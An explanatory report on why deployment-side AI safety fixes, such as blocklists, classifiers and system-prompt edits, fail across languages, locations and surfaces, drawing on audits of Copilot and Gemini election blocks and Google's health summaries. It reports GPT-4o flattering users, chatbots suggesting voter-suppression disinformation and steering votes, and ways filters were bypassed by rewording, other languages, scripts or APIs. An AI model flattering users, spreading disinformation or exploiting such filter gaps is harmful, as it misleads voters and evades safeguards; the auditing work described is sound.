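# Why AI safety fixes made for one language or market leave others exposed

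## What is a deployment-side safety fix, and what limits its reach?

A deployment-side safety fix is a safety measure that a company adds around an AI model it has already released. It does not change the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers, set during training, that turn a user's words into an answer. Typical examples are a blocklist, which stops any query or answer that matches a listed word, phrase or pattern; a safety classifier, which is a separate model that scores text for harm and blocks it above some threshold; and feature suppression, which switches a feature off for certain queries, users or places. A model-side fix changes the weights, through further training or direct editing.

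Deployment-side fixes are changes to a product's code and settings, which differ between versions of the product. A company can block a harmful answer in English on its website but unintentionally leave the same answer available in Portuguese or in its phone app.

Such a gap can affect many people. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by June 2026 over half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DoNews' Chinese news item *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Together, these figures suggest that more than 600 million people a week use ChatGPT mainly in a language other than English. This estimate is rough because the June share covers only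 adults on individual plans, while the December total may include others. OpenAI also assigns each user the language of the largest share of their messages, so someone who writes mostly in English and occasionally in Hindi counts as an English user but still needs a filter that works in Hindi.

### One query, step by step

Suppose someone asks an AI search product whether wild mushrooms are safe to eat after boiling, and it answers yes. This advice is dangerous because boiling does not destroy the death cap's toxins. The company wants to stop it today and can intervene in at least six places.

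The query goes first to an input filter, which compares it with a blocklist or passes it to a classifier. If the filter finds a problem, the product returns a stock apology or points the person to another resource (Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul, 2025, *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*). The company could add the phrase "wild mushrooms" to the blocklist. It could also lower the classifier's threshold, say from a harm score of 0.8 to 0.6, which would catch more mushroom questions but also more queries on other topics.

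If the query gets through, the product adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the user does not normally see. One more sentence in that prompt could forbid the model to judge whether a wild mushroom is edible. An AI search product also looks up web pages to support its answer. Çetin and colleagues divide this process into indexing (which pages the system can find), ranking (which pages come first) and context selection (which snippets go to the model). If the bad advice came from a foraging blog, the company could drop the blog from the index and leave the rest as it was.

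The model then produces text. The company can get a different answer from the same input only by changing the weights, so a fix at this step is model-side. An output filter, often another classifier, then checks the answer and may replace it with a standard message. Finally, display rules in ordinary product code determine whether an AI answer appears above the search results, appears with a warning, or does not appear. Google used this kind of feature suppression when it removed some AI health summaries from its search pages. In 2024, Microsoft and Google used blocks outside the model to make their chatbots refuse election questions.

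Developers increasingly combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, calls this practice defence-in-depth. When one safeguard fails, another may still prevent the harm.

Researchers divide the layers slightly differently. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) borrow from the study of social platforms and call a layer on top of the model "active" moderation and fine-tuning "passive" moderation. Çetin and colleagues distinguish moderating content from moderating behaviour, but system prompts fall into both categories. An easier test is whether the fix changes the model's weights, and it works even for unusual cases. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*,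 Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) train a short string of numbers, about 0.003% of the size of the model Llama-2-7B, and place it in front of every prompt to steer the model toward safer answers. Their patch is deployment-side even though it involves training, because the model's own weights stay frozen.

### Why the quick fix usually sits outside the model

In April 2025 OpenAI used both kinds of remedy within about two days, so their speeds can be compared unusually directly. An update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, had made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company finished the rollout on a Friday, had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt late that night to reduce much of the harm immediately. On Monday it began to restore the previous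 model, which took around 24 hours. That model already existed, whereas a corrected one would have needed new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then offline evaluations, hands-on checks by experts, safety tests and a trial on a small group of users.

Retraining costs money as well as time. Arif and colleagues point out that it requires computing power, data collection and long validation, and they say major versions usually come out once or twice a year. OpenAI moved faster with GPT-4o, releasing five major updates in roughly its first year, but that is still only about one every ten weeks. Adding a blocklist entry may take one engineer a few minutes, plus whatever testing the company chooses to do.

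An episode at OpenAI bears on how reversible and precise deployment-side fixes are. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a training reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI had applied the reward only under that personality, yet during training goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. GPT-5.5 was already in training when staff found the cause, so they added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI also published a command that launches Codex without the instruction.

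No such command can undo a training reward, and the effects of training are hard to confine. Google ran into the same problem when it fine-tuned Gemini to depict diverse people. The chatbot then answered requests for a pope or a Nazi officer with images of a Black woman, a case Stanusch and colleagues cite as fine-tuning that backfired.

This untidiness may, however, help a fix spread across languages. A refusal that a company trains into the weights in English has some chance of carrying over to Portuguese, because the same weights process both. A blocklist entry carries over only if the two languages share the word. System prompts fall somewhere in between. The Codex instruction lists six English words, but a language model may well apply it to the German *Kobold*, which a string match on those words would miss. But a system prompt can also have effects its writers did not intend. Willison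 (2025), a programmer who compared ChatGPT's system prompts from before and after the flattery fix, noted that the old one had told the model to adapt to the user's tone. An OpenAI employee whom Willison quotes conceded that it had "unintended behavior effects".

Çetin and colleagues call system prompt edits the preferred mechanism for quick fixes, citing their speed. Reversibility probably matters about as much, because a manager responding to bad press can approve an imperfect rule if the company can withdraw it the next day.

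### Four boundaries

The rule somebody writes that night will apply only under certain conditions. At least four are worth distinguishing, though people tend to lump them together as "language" or "country".

- **Prompt language:** whatever language the person types in.
- **Interface language:** the language of the buttons and menus.
- **Location:** where the product takes the user to be, usually from the internet address or the account settings. Companies often group countries into markets, which they treat as one for launches, law and staffing.
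- **Surface:** the way in to the model, such as the website, the phone app or the programming interface (API) through which other companies' software uses it.

These are easy to confuse because many products combine two of them, the interface language and the country or region, into a single setting called a locale, such as "Spanish (Mexico)". A locale doesn't determine which language a person will type in, and many people type English into a Spanish interface or the reverse.

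In the mushroom example, suppose the company blocks the English phrase "wild mushrooms" with a check in the website's own code, and has switched the check on only for the United States, where the complaint arose. Each row after the first changes one condition.

| Prompt language | Interface language | Location | Surface | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | United States | Website | Stock refusal |
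| English | **Spanish** | United States | Website | Stock refusal |
| **Spanish** | English | United States | Website | Harmful answer |
| English | English | **Ireland** | Website | Harmful answer |
| English | English | United States | **Phone app** | Harmful answer |

The fix still works when the interface changes, but it fails in the other three cases. Each failure needs its own repair. The person typing in Spanish needs a Spanish blocklist, the person in Dublin needs a changed setting, and the person on the phone needs new code in the app. The pattern depends on the design. If the company had tied the rule to the English interface, for instance, the fix would also fail in the Spanish-interface row.

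Ten prompt languages, ten interface languages, twenty countries and three surfaces make 6,000 combinations, and a company that checks its fix only where the complaint arose has checked one of them. Outside auditors face just as many combinations and usually vary one condition at a time. In their automated audit of Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, Stanusch and colleagues asked election questions in ten languages while keeping the browser settings fixed and, where possible, using a Dutch internet address. This is a sound way to isolate the effect of the prompt's language, but it doesn't show what someone in Warsaw with a Polish interface would have received.

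### Measuring whether a fix holds

Four measures are enough for most comparisons between languages. The block rate is the share of test prompts a product blocks, out of those it should block. The miss rate is the share it lets through, or one minus the block rate. The parity gap is the difference in block rate between two languages on the same set of prompts. Over-blocking means stopping harmless queries or answers, and testers can measure it as a share of harmless prompts.

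Suppose a tester writes 200 English prompts that a product ought to block, has them translated into Portuguese, and runs both sets. The product blocks 180 in English and 110 in Portuguese. The block rates are 90% and 55%, so the parity gap is 35 percentage points. The miss rates are 10% and 45%, so on these prompts a Portuguese speaker gets a harmful answer 4.5 times as often as an English speaker. Readers need the block rates as well as the gap, because a product that blocks nothing in either language has a parity gap of zero.

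If the two runs are treated as independent samples, the 35-point gap, measured with 200 prompts in each language, has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. With only 20 prompts in each language, the margin would be about 25 points, too wide to tell a severe gap from a modest one. Chatbots can also answer the same prompt differently each time, so Stanusch and colleagues ran each prompt twice in their automated audit. They report a "moderation rate", the share of election prompts that the chatbot refused. This equals the block rate only if one accepts that the chatbot should have refused every one of those prompts.

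Defence-in-depth can shrink the parity gap while increasing the ratio between the two languages' miss rates. If two filters run in sequence, each with the rates above, and fail independently, the English miss rate falls to 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%, and the Portuguese rate to 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%. The parity gap shrinks from 35 points to 19, but Portuguese speakers now get harmful answers about twenty times as often as English speakers, up from 4.5 times. Independence is an optimistic assumption. If the developers built both filters mainly from English examples, the same Portuguese prompts may get past both. In the worst case, the second filter adds nothing and the Portuguese miss rate stays at 45%.

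A company could close the original gap by lowering the classifier's threshold for Portuguese until it blocks 90% of the harmful prompts, as it does in English. Suppose the tester then runs 200 harmless questions, such as how long to fry supermarket mushrooms, and the product blocks 10 of them in English (5%) and 50 in Portuguese (25%). A test set of only harmful prompts would not show this difference in over-blocking, and the two languages would appear equally well served.

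## What happened when chatbots were told to refuse election questions?

Elections are the best-documented case of a fix applied at deployment that worked in one language and failed in others. Several groups tested Microsoft's and Google's chatbots in up to ten languages, before and after the companies added their 2024 election blocks.

### How the blocks came about

In autumn 2023, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European groups that investigate algorithms, audited Microsoft's Bing Chat (now Copilot). Their report, *Generative AI and elections* (2023), covers that October's elections in Switzerland and the German states of Bavaria and Hesse. Thirteen coders labelled 1,374 answers. About three in ten contained a factual error, such as a wrong election date or an invented scandal, and 39% evaded the question. So the chatbot was turning away many questions even before Microsoft added an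 election block. It evaded 58% of questions in French, 35% in German and 28% in English. Errors were most common in German, where 37% of answers contained one, compared with 20% in English.

The auditors sent Microsoft six German prompts that had drawn bad answers, and Microsoft said it had corrected some of the answers. In November the auditors reran those prompts along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen. The chatbot now reported the Bavarian polls correctly. In response to a German question, it had earlier recommended four Telegram channels for news on the Swiss elections, three of them extremist or leaning that way. It now answered that question with a one-line refusal in English. But two of three prompts about corruption allegations still produced made-up stories.

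The Telegram fix was also limited. For *Don't Bother Asking AI About the EU Elections*, a May 2024 article for the German newsroom Correctiv, Marinov asked Copilot in German for Telegram channels about the European election. One of its suggestions was the channel of a members' magazine of the far-right party AfD. Either the earlier refusal had covered only the Swiss elections, or Microsoft had since withdrawn it.

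Google restricted election questions on its chatbot Gemini country by country. It announced the restrictions for the United States in December 2023, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024). By March 2024 they were live in the US and India, as Field reported in *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*, and TechCrunch expected them next in other large countries with upcoming elections. Gemini responded to election questions with a stock message that pointed people to Google Search. Tech Monitor received this message even when it asked how to register to vote in the UK. By early June the policy covered India, the US, the UK and the EU, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (2024).

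Google's rollout was uneven across languages in the EU. In the week of its March announcement, testers put ten questions in each of ten languages to four chatbots for Democracy Reporting International's *Are Chatbots Misinforming Us About the European Elections?* (2024). Gemini consistently refused only in Spanish and answered most questions in the other nine languages, including English. The testers found no explanation for this pattern. A block built for American voters might well have covered Spanish, but it should have covered English too.

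In *Chatbots*, a report published by AI Forensics in July 2024, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues describe a joint test with the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur. They gave Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT ten prompts, in English and Dutch, that asked for campaign strategies for the European election. One asked for a plan to dissuade Dutch voters from voting. Copilot advised spreading "deliberately incorrect information" through anonymous channels, and suggested the slogan that the EU wants to ban Dutch cheese. After Nieuwsuur contacted the companies, Gemini refused all ten prompts in both languages. Copilot stopped suggesting disinformation, and in May it began to refuse election prompts too. Microsoft was also facing questions from the European Commission about its chatbot's election risks.

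Copilot's block was inconsistent from the start. When Marinov asked who was leading the German parties' lists for the European election, Copilot declined in English and suggested a Bing search. In German, it named one candidate correctly and reported finding nothing on the rest. In Russian, it named five politicians, none of whom was leading a list.

*When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*, from Democracy Reporting International, covers a second round of tests, run later in May. This time the testers asked only five questions about voting procedure, again in ten languages. Gemini refused all 50. Copilot refused every question in English and Portuguese but only some in the other languages, and the testers found no pattern in which ones. It gave 30 specific answers in total, so it refused at most 20 questions. Ten of those refusals were in English and Portuguese, which leaves at most ten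 for the 40 questions in the other eight languages, a block rate of at most 25%.

Copilot's wrong or partly wrong answers to these five questions fell from 21 in March to 11 in May, almost entirely because it answered less often. People who still got an answer were about as likely to be misled as before. In March, when Copilot refused nothing, 42% of its answers were at least partly wrong, compared with 37% in May.

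### Copilot in ten languages

AI Forensics ran the largest language comparison on 17 and 18 July 2024, with researchers and students in Amsterdam. Romano and colleagues wrote 50 prompts about the European Parliament election, held that June, and 50 about the coming US presidential election. The questions were ordinary, such as how often elections take place, who the most honest candidate is, and whether to vote left or right. They used Google Translate to put the prompts into nine more languages, and native speakers checked the translations. The team ran every prompt twice in each language from Dutch internet addresses, for a total of 2,000 queries.

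Refusals were easy to count because Copilot always used the same stock sentence, which appeared in a different element of the web page from its normal answers. This suggests that a layer outside the model produced the refusals.

For the European election, Copilot blocked 502 of 1,000 queries. The rates by language were as follows.

| Prompt language | Block rate | Miss rate | Miss rate relative to English |
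|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 10% | 1 |
| Polish | 80% | 20% | 2 |
| Italian | 74% | 26% | 2.6 |
| French | 72% | 28% | 2.8 |
| Spanish | 58% | 42% | 4.2 |
| German | 28% | 72% | 7.2 |
| Dutch, Greek, Romanian, Swedish | 20–30% | 70–80% | 7–8 |

A question in German was therefore about seven times as likely to get through as the same question in English. Two runs of the same prompt are not independent, so it is safer to treat the sample as 50 prompts per language than as 100 responses. On that basis, the 62-point gap between English and German has a margin of error of about 15 points, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Chance could explain the 8-point gap between Polish and French, which has a margin of about 17 points.

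The complaints that led to these blocks were about answers on German, Swiss and Dutch elections, many of them in German or Dutch. Yet Microsoft's block worked best in English, and German and Dutch were among the languages where it worked worst. The number of speakers does not explain this, since German has the most native speakers in the EU, and Polish, with far fewer, had a block rate of 80%. Stanusch and colleagues consider a lack of data, a technical oversight and a deliberate decision as possible causes, but could not tell which was right because Microsoft has not disclosed its rules.

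The results for the American election make a purely linguistic explanation harder to defend. English was again the most heavily blocked language, at 96%, and German and Greek stayed at around 20%. But Romanian rose to 64% and Swedish to about half. The filter could evidently detect many election questions in Romanian, yet it blocked more of them when they were about a foreign election than when they were about electing Romania's own representatives in Brussels. Romano and colleagues call this tilt in Microsoft's approach "Anglo-tropism", a term that fits the Romanian and English results better than the Polish ones.

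Not every miss does harm, because the chatbot may answer correctly. A German study by AlgorithmWatch from summer 2024 found that Copilot got 5–10% of its 2024 election answers wrong. Democracy Reporting International, using harder questions and stricter marking, found 37%. If the error rate was the same in both languages, between 4 and 27 of every 100 German questions would have ended in a wrong answer, compared with between 0.5 and 4 in English. At either end of the range, German speakers would have received wrong answers about seven times as often.

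There are other reasons to read the table with care. The test covered only one location. The European election was already over, and Microsoft may have cared less about it by then. Some of the prompts were harmless. A voter who asks whether voting is compulsory and is sent to a search page doesn't get an answer, so one could argue that the German version served people better on such questions.

### Which words set off the block

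The researchers also tried to identify which words triggered the filter. In a manual test in the spring, they took the ten campaign prompts from the Nieuwsuur investigation, in English and Polish, and removed election-related words step by step until the chatbot answered. The words whose removal let a prompt through were presumably the triggers. In Polish, they found only one such word for Copilot, which answered nine of the ten prompts without restriction. They found many more for Gemini in both languages.

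This seems inconsistent with the 80% block rate for Polish two months later. Microsoft may have extended its Polish rules in between. Or the rules may have blocked voters' questions more reliably than requests for a campaign strategy, in which case they were weakest against the prompts that had caused the scandal.

In July, Stanusch and colleagues tested ten prompts about each election in five languages, changing only the phrase that named the election and using five variants each time. "European parliamentary elections" led to a refusal in 81% of cases and "Euro elections" in 62%. For the American vote, the rates ranged from 84% for "US elections" to 98% for "US presidential elections". Dutch prompts were refused 39% of the time with the European phrases and 74% with the American ones. The German results need particular caution because the published list gives the German variants for the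 EU in English. This may be an error in the table, or the test may have mixed the two languages.

Of the 50 published English questions about the European election, 14 do not contain the word "election" ("Why did so many vote for the Greens?" is one). Copilot blocked 90 of the 100 English runs, but only 72 runs contained the word, so it must have blocked at least 18 of the 28 that did not. In German it blocked only 28 runs. Even if all 28 named an election, and assuming the translations kept the word, Copilot answered at least 44 of the 72 runs that did. The English block therefore caught more than the word "election", while most German questions that used the word got through. A word list filled in properly only for English could produce this pattern, but so could a classifier that was weak in German.

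### Gemini's block on the website and in the API

Google's block was far more consistent. Romano and colleagues typed 100 questions into Gemini's website in English, German, Polish, Dutch and Romanian, and it refused 98. Copilot blocked about 50% of the same sample. The two questions Gemini didn't refuse were requests in German for the latest election news, which it answered with links to YouTube Music. ChatGPT had no election block, and it wrongly told the testers that no EU country makes voting in European elections compulsory.

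Gemini's result shows that in 2024 a large company could already block a topic almost completely in several languages. Google did this by having Gemini refuse nearly every question about elections, including those with simple, undisputed answers. Democracy Reporting International considered this responsible, because a voter who gets no answer will look elsewhere. Gemini's answers still differed between languages when a question fell outside the block. When Marinov asked whether China is democratic, Gemini clearly said no in German but gave vague answers in English and Russian.

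Gemini's website had been refusing the ten campaign prompts since April, but the block did not extend to the API. On 11 July, Romano and colleagues sent the prompts in English to three Gemini models and eight OpenAI models through their APIs, and none of the 110 responses was a refusal. Two of the Gemini models offered ways to dissuade Dutch voters from voting, and one of them suggested false claims about registration deadlines.

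AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* gives an idea of the errors that the website's block prevented. Ahead of three German state elections in September 2024, between 45% and 60% of Gemini's answers through the API were inaccurate, while the website blocked election questions very effectively. Companies that use the API should arguably set their own rules, and some, such as a news archive, may need a model that discusses elections. But a small firm that adds Gemini to its customer-service page is unlikely to know that it has to rebuild Google's election block itself.

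### German improves and English gets worse

The same study has the clearest evidence that a complaint can get a faulty block on election questions fixed in the language the complaint is about. AlgorithmWatch wrote 817 prompts about the elections in Thuringia, Saxony and Brandenburg and collected almost 600,000 responses from four models between late July and the end of September. In August, Copilot blocked about 35% of the questions, close to the 28% that AI Forensics had measured in July with different German prompts. AlgorithmWatch reported its findings on the first two elections to the companies and used the Brandenburg vote on 22 September to check for changes. By then, Copilot was blocking about 80% of the questions, but the other companies' models showed no change.

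Given the timing, the report probably caused the improvement, though without a second language for comparison, one can't rule out a general update. Copilot often refused questions about election procedure, but it still blocked some prompts about parties or candidates only 2% of the time. The overall block rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. AlgorithmWatch asked companies to extend their safeguards to candidates, since false claims about a named person can do them lasting damage.

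At around the same time, the block weakened in other languages. Three months after their first tests, Stanusch and colleagues retested Copilot with the 50 European prompts in English, Polish, Dutch and Romanian. The block rate had dropped from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. All four languages were now at roughly 30%, so the gap between them had almost disappeared, but only because English speakers had lost most of their protection. Microsoft had not announced the change, so the researchers found it by accident.

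German's 80% and English's 30% are not directly comparable, because the German figure concerns state elections that were days away and the English one a European election that was months in the past. They therefore do not show that the two languages had switched order. Microsoft may have relaxed a rule it no longer needed. If so, the rule depended on the electoral calendar as well as on language, and an auditor who tested at the wrong time would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both.

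By January 2025 the block was working in both German and English, at least for basic questions. In *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, another study for Democracy Reporting International, Weinmann and Allen asked six chatbots 15 questions in each language about the procedure for Germany's federal election. Copilot and Gemini refused all of them. With only 15 questions per language, the test could have failed to detect a true miss rate of up to about 18%. Gemini also refused seven further questions about political topics, such as which party to choose if one worries about immigration. Copilot answered them, and the testers rated 9 of its 14 answers as biased. AlgorithmWatch had noticed the same boundary between procedural and political questions in September.

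### Tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests suggest that chatbots now answer many of the questions that Google and Microsoft once blocked. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection authority warned that chatbots were steering voters towards parties that did not necessarily match their views (Digital Watch, *Dutch watchdog warns AI chatbots threaten election integrity*). Researchers in Denmark found that the most popular chatbots tend to favour certain parties when asked for voting advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

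The Hungarian election of 2026 offers the sharpest contrast with 2024. *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, tested ChatGPT and Gemini with a Hungarian language setting and a Hungarian location. Researchers gave each chatbot sets of political views that exactly matched a party's positions, asked whom to vote for, and repeated each request ten times. When the views matched those of the governing party, Fidesz, Gemini identified Fidesz in every run and explicitly recommended it. When they matched those of the main opposition party, Tisza, Gemini named Tisza as the best match in only 10% of runs, and ChatGPT never did. Both chatbots sometimes said they could not give voting advice, then gave an analysis that pointed to particular parties.

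Less than two years earlier, Google's restrictions had covered the whole EU, and Gemini had refused even to explain how to register. Google may have lifted the block since then, or it may never have worked well in Hungarian. We can't tell which, because Liberties tested only in Hungarian, and neither AI Forensics nor Democracy Reporting International had included Hungarian in 2024. Running the same prompts in English on the same day would have helped show which explanation was right.

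Evidence from the United States makes the first explanation more likely. In a test by the company Forum AI, Gemini and three other chatbots answered election questions, and nearly 36% of their answers contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Some suppression continues. During the study behind States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search began replacing its written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, and seemed to do so more for election queries than for other topics.

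Several companies now try to answer election questions well rather than refuse them. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says accurate, impartial answers about elections can help democracy. According to Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Anthropic shows banners that direct users to TurboVote, a voter-information service from the American nonprofit Democracy Works. OpenAI uses the same nonprofit for voting procedures and the Associated Press for results in the US and Brazil. These measures are also deployment-side fixes, and each depends on a partner that covers particular countries.

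According to the Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human Rights Topics*, most evaluations stay within one country and rarely examine how chatbots treat the same contested topic in several languages. None of the tests described here from after January 2025 compared an election block across languages.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a large study, does compare languages, but it measures accuracy. It put questions about voting in ten US states to six models in English and Spanish. On ordinary voter questions, 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish answers were accurate and complete. Most of the difference arose because the Spanish answers more often got the main point right but left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification. On questions built around false claims, the models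 rejected the claim almost as often in Spanish (89% of answers) as in English (91%).

These results are weak evidence about blocks on election questions, because de la Fuente and colleagues tested five of the six models through APIs. They note that an API may lack the consumer product's filters and election safeguards, as Gemini's did in the 2024 tests. They had to question the sixth model, Meta's Muse Spark, by hand in its ordinary chatbot, where it gave accurate and complete answers to 61% of the voter questions in English and 38% in Spanish.

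## Why do blocklists and switched-off features stop at a language or a border?

Copilot's election block may have been uneven because it relied on a word list that was properly filled in only for English. Such lists are simple programs, and most of their failures in other languages come from how they compare text. Switched-off features fail because the switch usually depends partly on country or language.

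### How a blocklist compares text

Suppose the company from the mushroom example puts only "wild mushrooms" on its blocklist. Its software can compare a query with that entry in four ways, from strict to loose.

An exact match requires the same characters in the same order, but the designer still has to decide whether a blocklist entry can match part of a longer word. Google Cloud's tools for building chatbots offer both options. The entry "foo" matches "afoobar" with partial matching but not with word matching.

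A normalised match puts text into a standard form, for example by removing capitals and punctuation, before checking it against the blocklist. *Engrave Danger* (2021), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes one in unusual detail. The group tested the filter that checks what customers ask Apple to engrave on iPads and AirTags. The filter blocked "POO", and it also caught "P.O O" and "P00" because it ignored spaces, full stops and four other characters and treated a zero as the letter O.

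A pattern leaves part of the text open. If an asterisk stands for any run of characters, `wild*mushroom*` matches "wild mushroom" and "wild edible mushrooms", but also the unrelated question "Why did everyone go wild for mushroom coffee?"

The loosest method compares meanings. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. The product then blocks any query whose numbers are close enough to those of a blocklist entry. This could catch "fungi I picked in the forest", which has no word in common with "wild mushrooms". The method works better in languages the model handles well.

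Looser matching generally blocks more harmless text. Apple's filter matched entries even when an E was missing or an N was repeated, so an entry for a racial slur also blocked "banner".

### The same phrase in other languages

The first three methods all compare characters, so each language needs its own entries and brings its own difficulties. In the table, the pattern method uses a sensible pattern for each entry, such as `grzyb* leśn*` for Polish and `*wildpilz*` for German.

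| What changes | Entry on the list | What the user types | Exact | Normalised | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | wild mushrooms | Wild-mushrooms | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Language | wild mushrooms | setas silvestres (Spanish) | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Word endings | grzyby leśne (Polish) | grzybów leśnych | Misses | Misses | Catches |
| Compound word | Wildpilze (German) | Wildpilzsuppe | Misses | Misses | Catches |
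| Script | जंगली मशरूम (Hindi) | jangli mashroom | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Mixed languages | both the English and the Hindi entry | jangli mushrooms | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The Polish phrase has five forms in the plural alone, depending on its role in the sentence. A pattern built on the stems covers them all, but whoever writes it has to know the stems and which harmless questions they would also block. For example, *grzyb* is also the Polish word for mould on a wall, and a German pattern as broad as `*pilz*` would block questions about *Fußpilz* (athlete's foot).

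A blocklist can still catch some questions that mix languages. The English entry catches "Kya wild mushrooms safe hain?" because this Hindi question uses the English phrase. But "jangli mushrooms" combines a Hindi word with an English one, so it matches neither the Hindi entry nor the English one. A filter that matched by meaning could, in principle, catch every row of the table.

Normalisation needs local knowledge too. Apple's filter let a 4 stand for A and a 7 for T in French words, but generally not in American English ones. Word matching also requires a program to tell where words begin and end, which is harder in Chinese, Japanese and Thai because writers don't put spaces between words.

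A blocklist can miss offensive words when they are written in a different script from its entries. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran HurtLex, a public list of offensive words in over fifty languages, on test sentences in eleven languages. The Hindi entries were in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, but the Hindi test sentences used Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online does, so the list matched none of them.

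Commercial filters have similar limits. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a set of filters called Bedrock Guardrails that companies can add to an AI model. According to AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, the word filter supports English, French and Spanish. The topic filter relies on models, and its newer version supports about 100 languages and script variants, including Hindi in Latin letters. AWS warns that guardrails are "ineffective" in unsupported languages.

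Google Cloud requires a language code for every banned phrase, so developers using its chatbot tools have to consider language when they add one. If a banned phrase appears in the prompt or the answer, the model's reply fails, according to Google Cloud's *Agent settings*. But developers still have to write the phrases for each language. When AI Forensics looked for Polish words that triggered the election block in Microsoft's Copilot, it found only one.

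### Google's liver-test summaries

Rewording can get around a block even within one language. In January 2026, Google removed some of its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, after the Guardian reported that they gave misleading health advice. According to TechSpot, one had told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts said was the opposite of the right advice.

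Google removed the AI Overviews for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and "what is the ...". The summaries had listed numbers without allowing for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with serious liver disease might have concluded that their results were normal. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search produced an Overview two days after the Guardian reported the removals.

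The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reports that two shorter versions of the original queries, "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", still produced an AI Overview after the removals (LFT stands for liver function test). Google said it was reviewing these examples. According to Storyboard18, checks several hours after the Guardian's report found no Overview for the reworded queries either. But Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its conversational version of search.

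Google told The Independent that it does not comment on individual removals. It said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate". It also said it makes broad improvements where summaries lack context. Google left up other summaries that the Guardian had criticised, including some about cancer and mental health.

Google didn't explain its method, so we can only infer it from the results. A list of specific queries would produce these results. "Lft reference range" shares only the word "range" with the second removed query, so neither normalisation nor any reasonable matching pattern would have connected the two. Google may instead have changed a system that decides which queries get a summary, and that system may have treated the abbreviations differently.

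The news reports describe only searches in English, so they give no evidence of whether someone who asked the same question in German or Hindi that week still got the misleading summary.

### How quickly a list grows

To block the liver question everywhere with a list of queries, a company would need an entry for every phrasing in every language. Google offers AI Overviews in 98 languages and script variants, according to its *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Blocking the four known English phrasings and one equivalent of each in every other language would take 4 × 98 = 392 entries. Twenty phrasings, still a modest number for a common medical question, would take 1,960. If each phrasing had three inflected forms on average, the list would need 5,880 entries for this one question.

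For comparison, AWS limits a company's own word list to 10,000 entries of up to three words each, and the filter uses exact matching, according to *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. The liver queries are nine words long, so an AWS customer would have to block a shorter phrase, such as "liver blood tests". That would also stop people from asking where to get liver blood tests or how to prepare for them.

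One pattern can cover many word forms, so patterns reduce the number of blocklist entries, but each language still needs its own set. Machine translation can easily turn an English entry into the other 97 versions, but it tends to give one standard wording per language, and the liver case shows how little one wording covers. Google advises people to "ask multiple versions" of a question to get the best answers. This is good advice for checking an AI summary, but it also makes it likely that somebody will find a phrasing outside the list.

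### Words and what people do with them

Sabadin and colleagues see a deeper problem than missing entries. They argue that filters look for words, whereas people do harm through acts such as demanding money or isolating someone. These acts recur in every language, but the words differ. In their example, no word list can distinguish an unknown adult who writes "don't tell your mum about our chats" to a 13-year-old from the child's older sibling who sends the same message about a surprise present.

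Their test of HurtLex supports the argument's second half, about what word lists do. For each language, they used about 140 hateful sentences without slurs or profanity and about 900 harmless ones that resemble hate speech, such as a sentence that quotes an insult to reject it. In English, the list flagged 53% of the harmless sentences and missed 61% of the hateful ones. In Arabic, where the list matched far less, it flagged only 4% of the harmless sentences but missed every hateful one.

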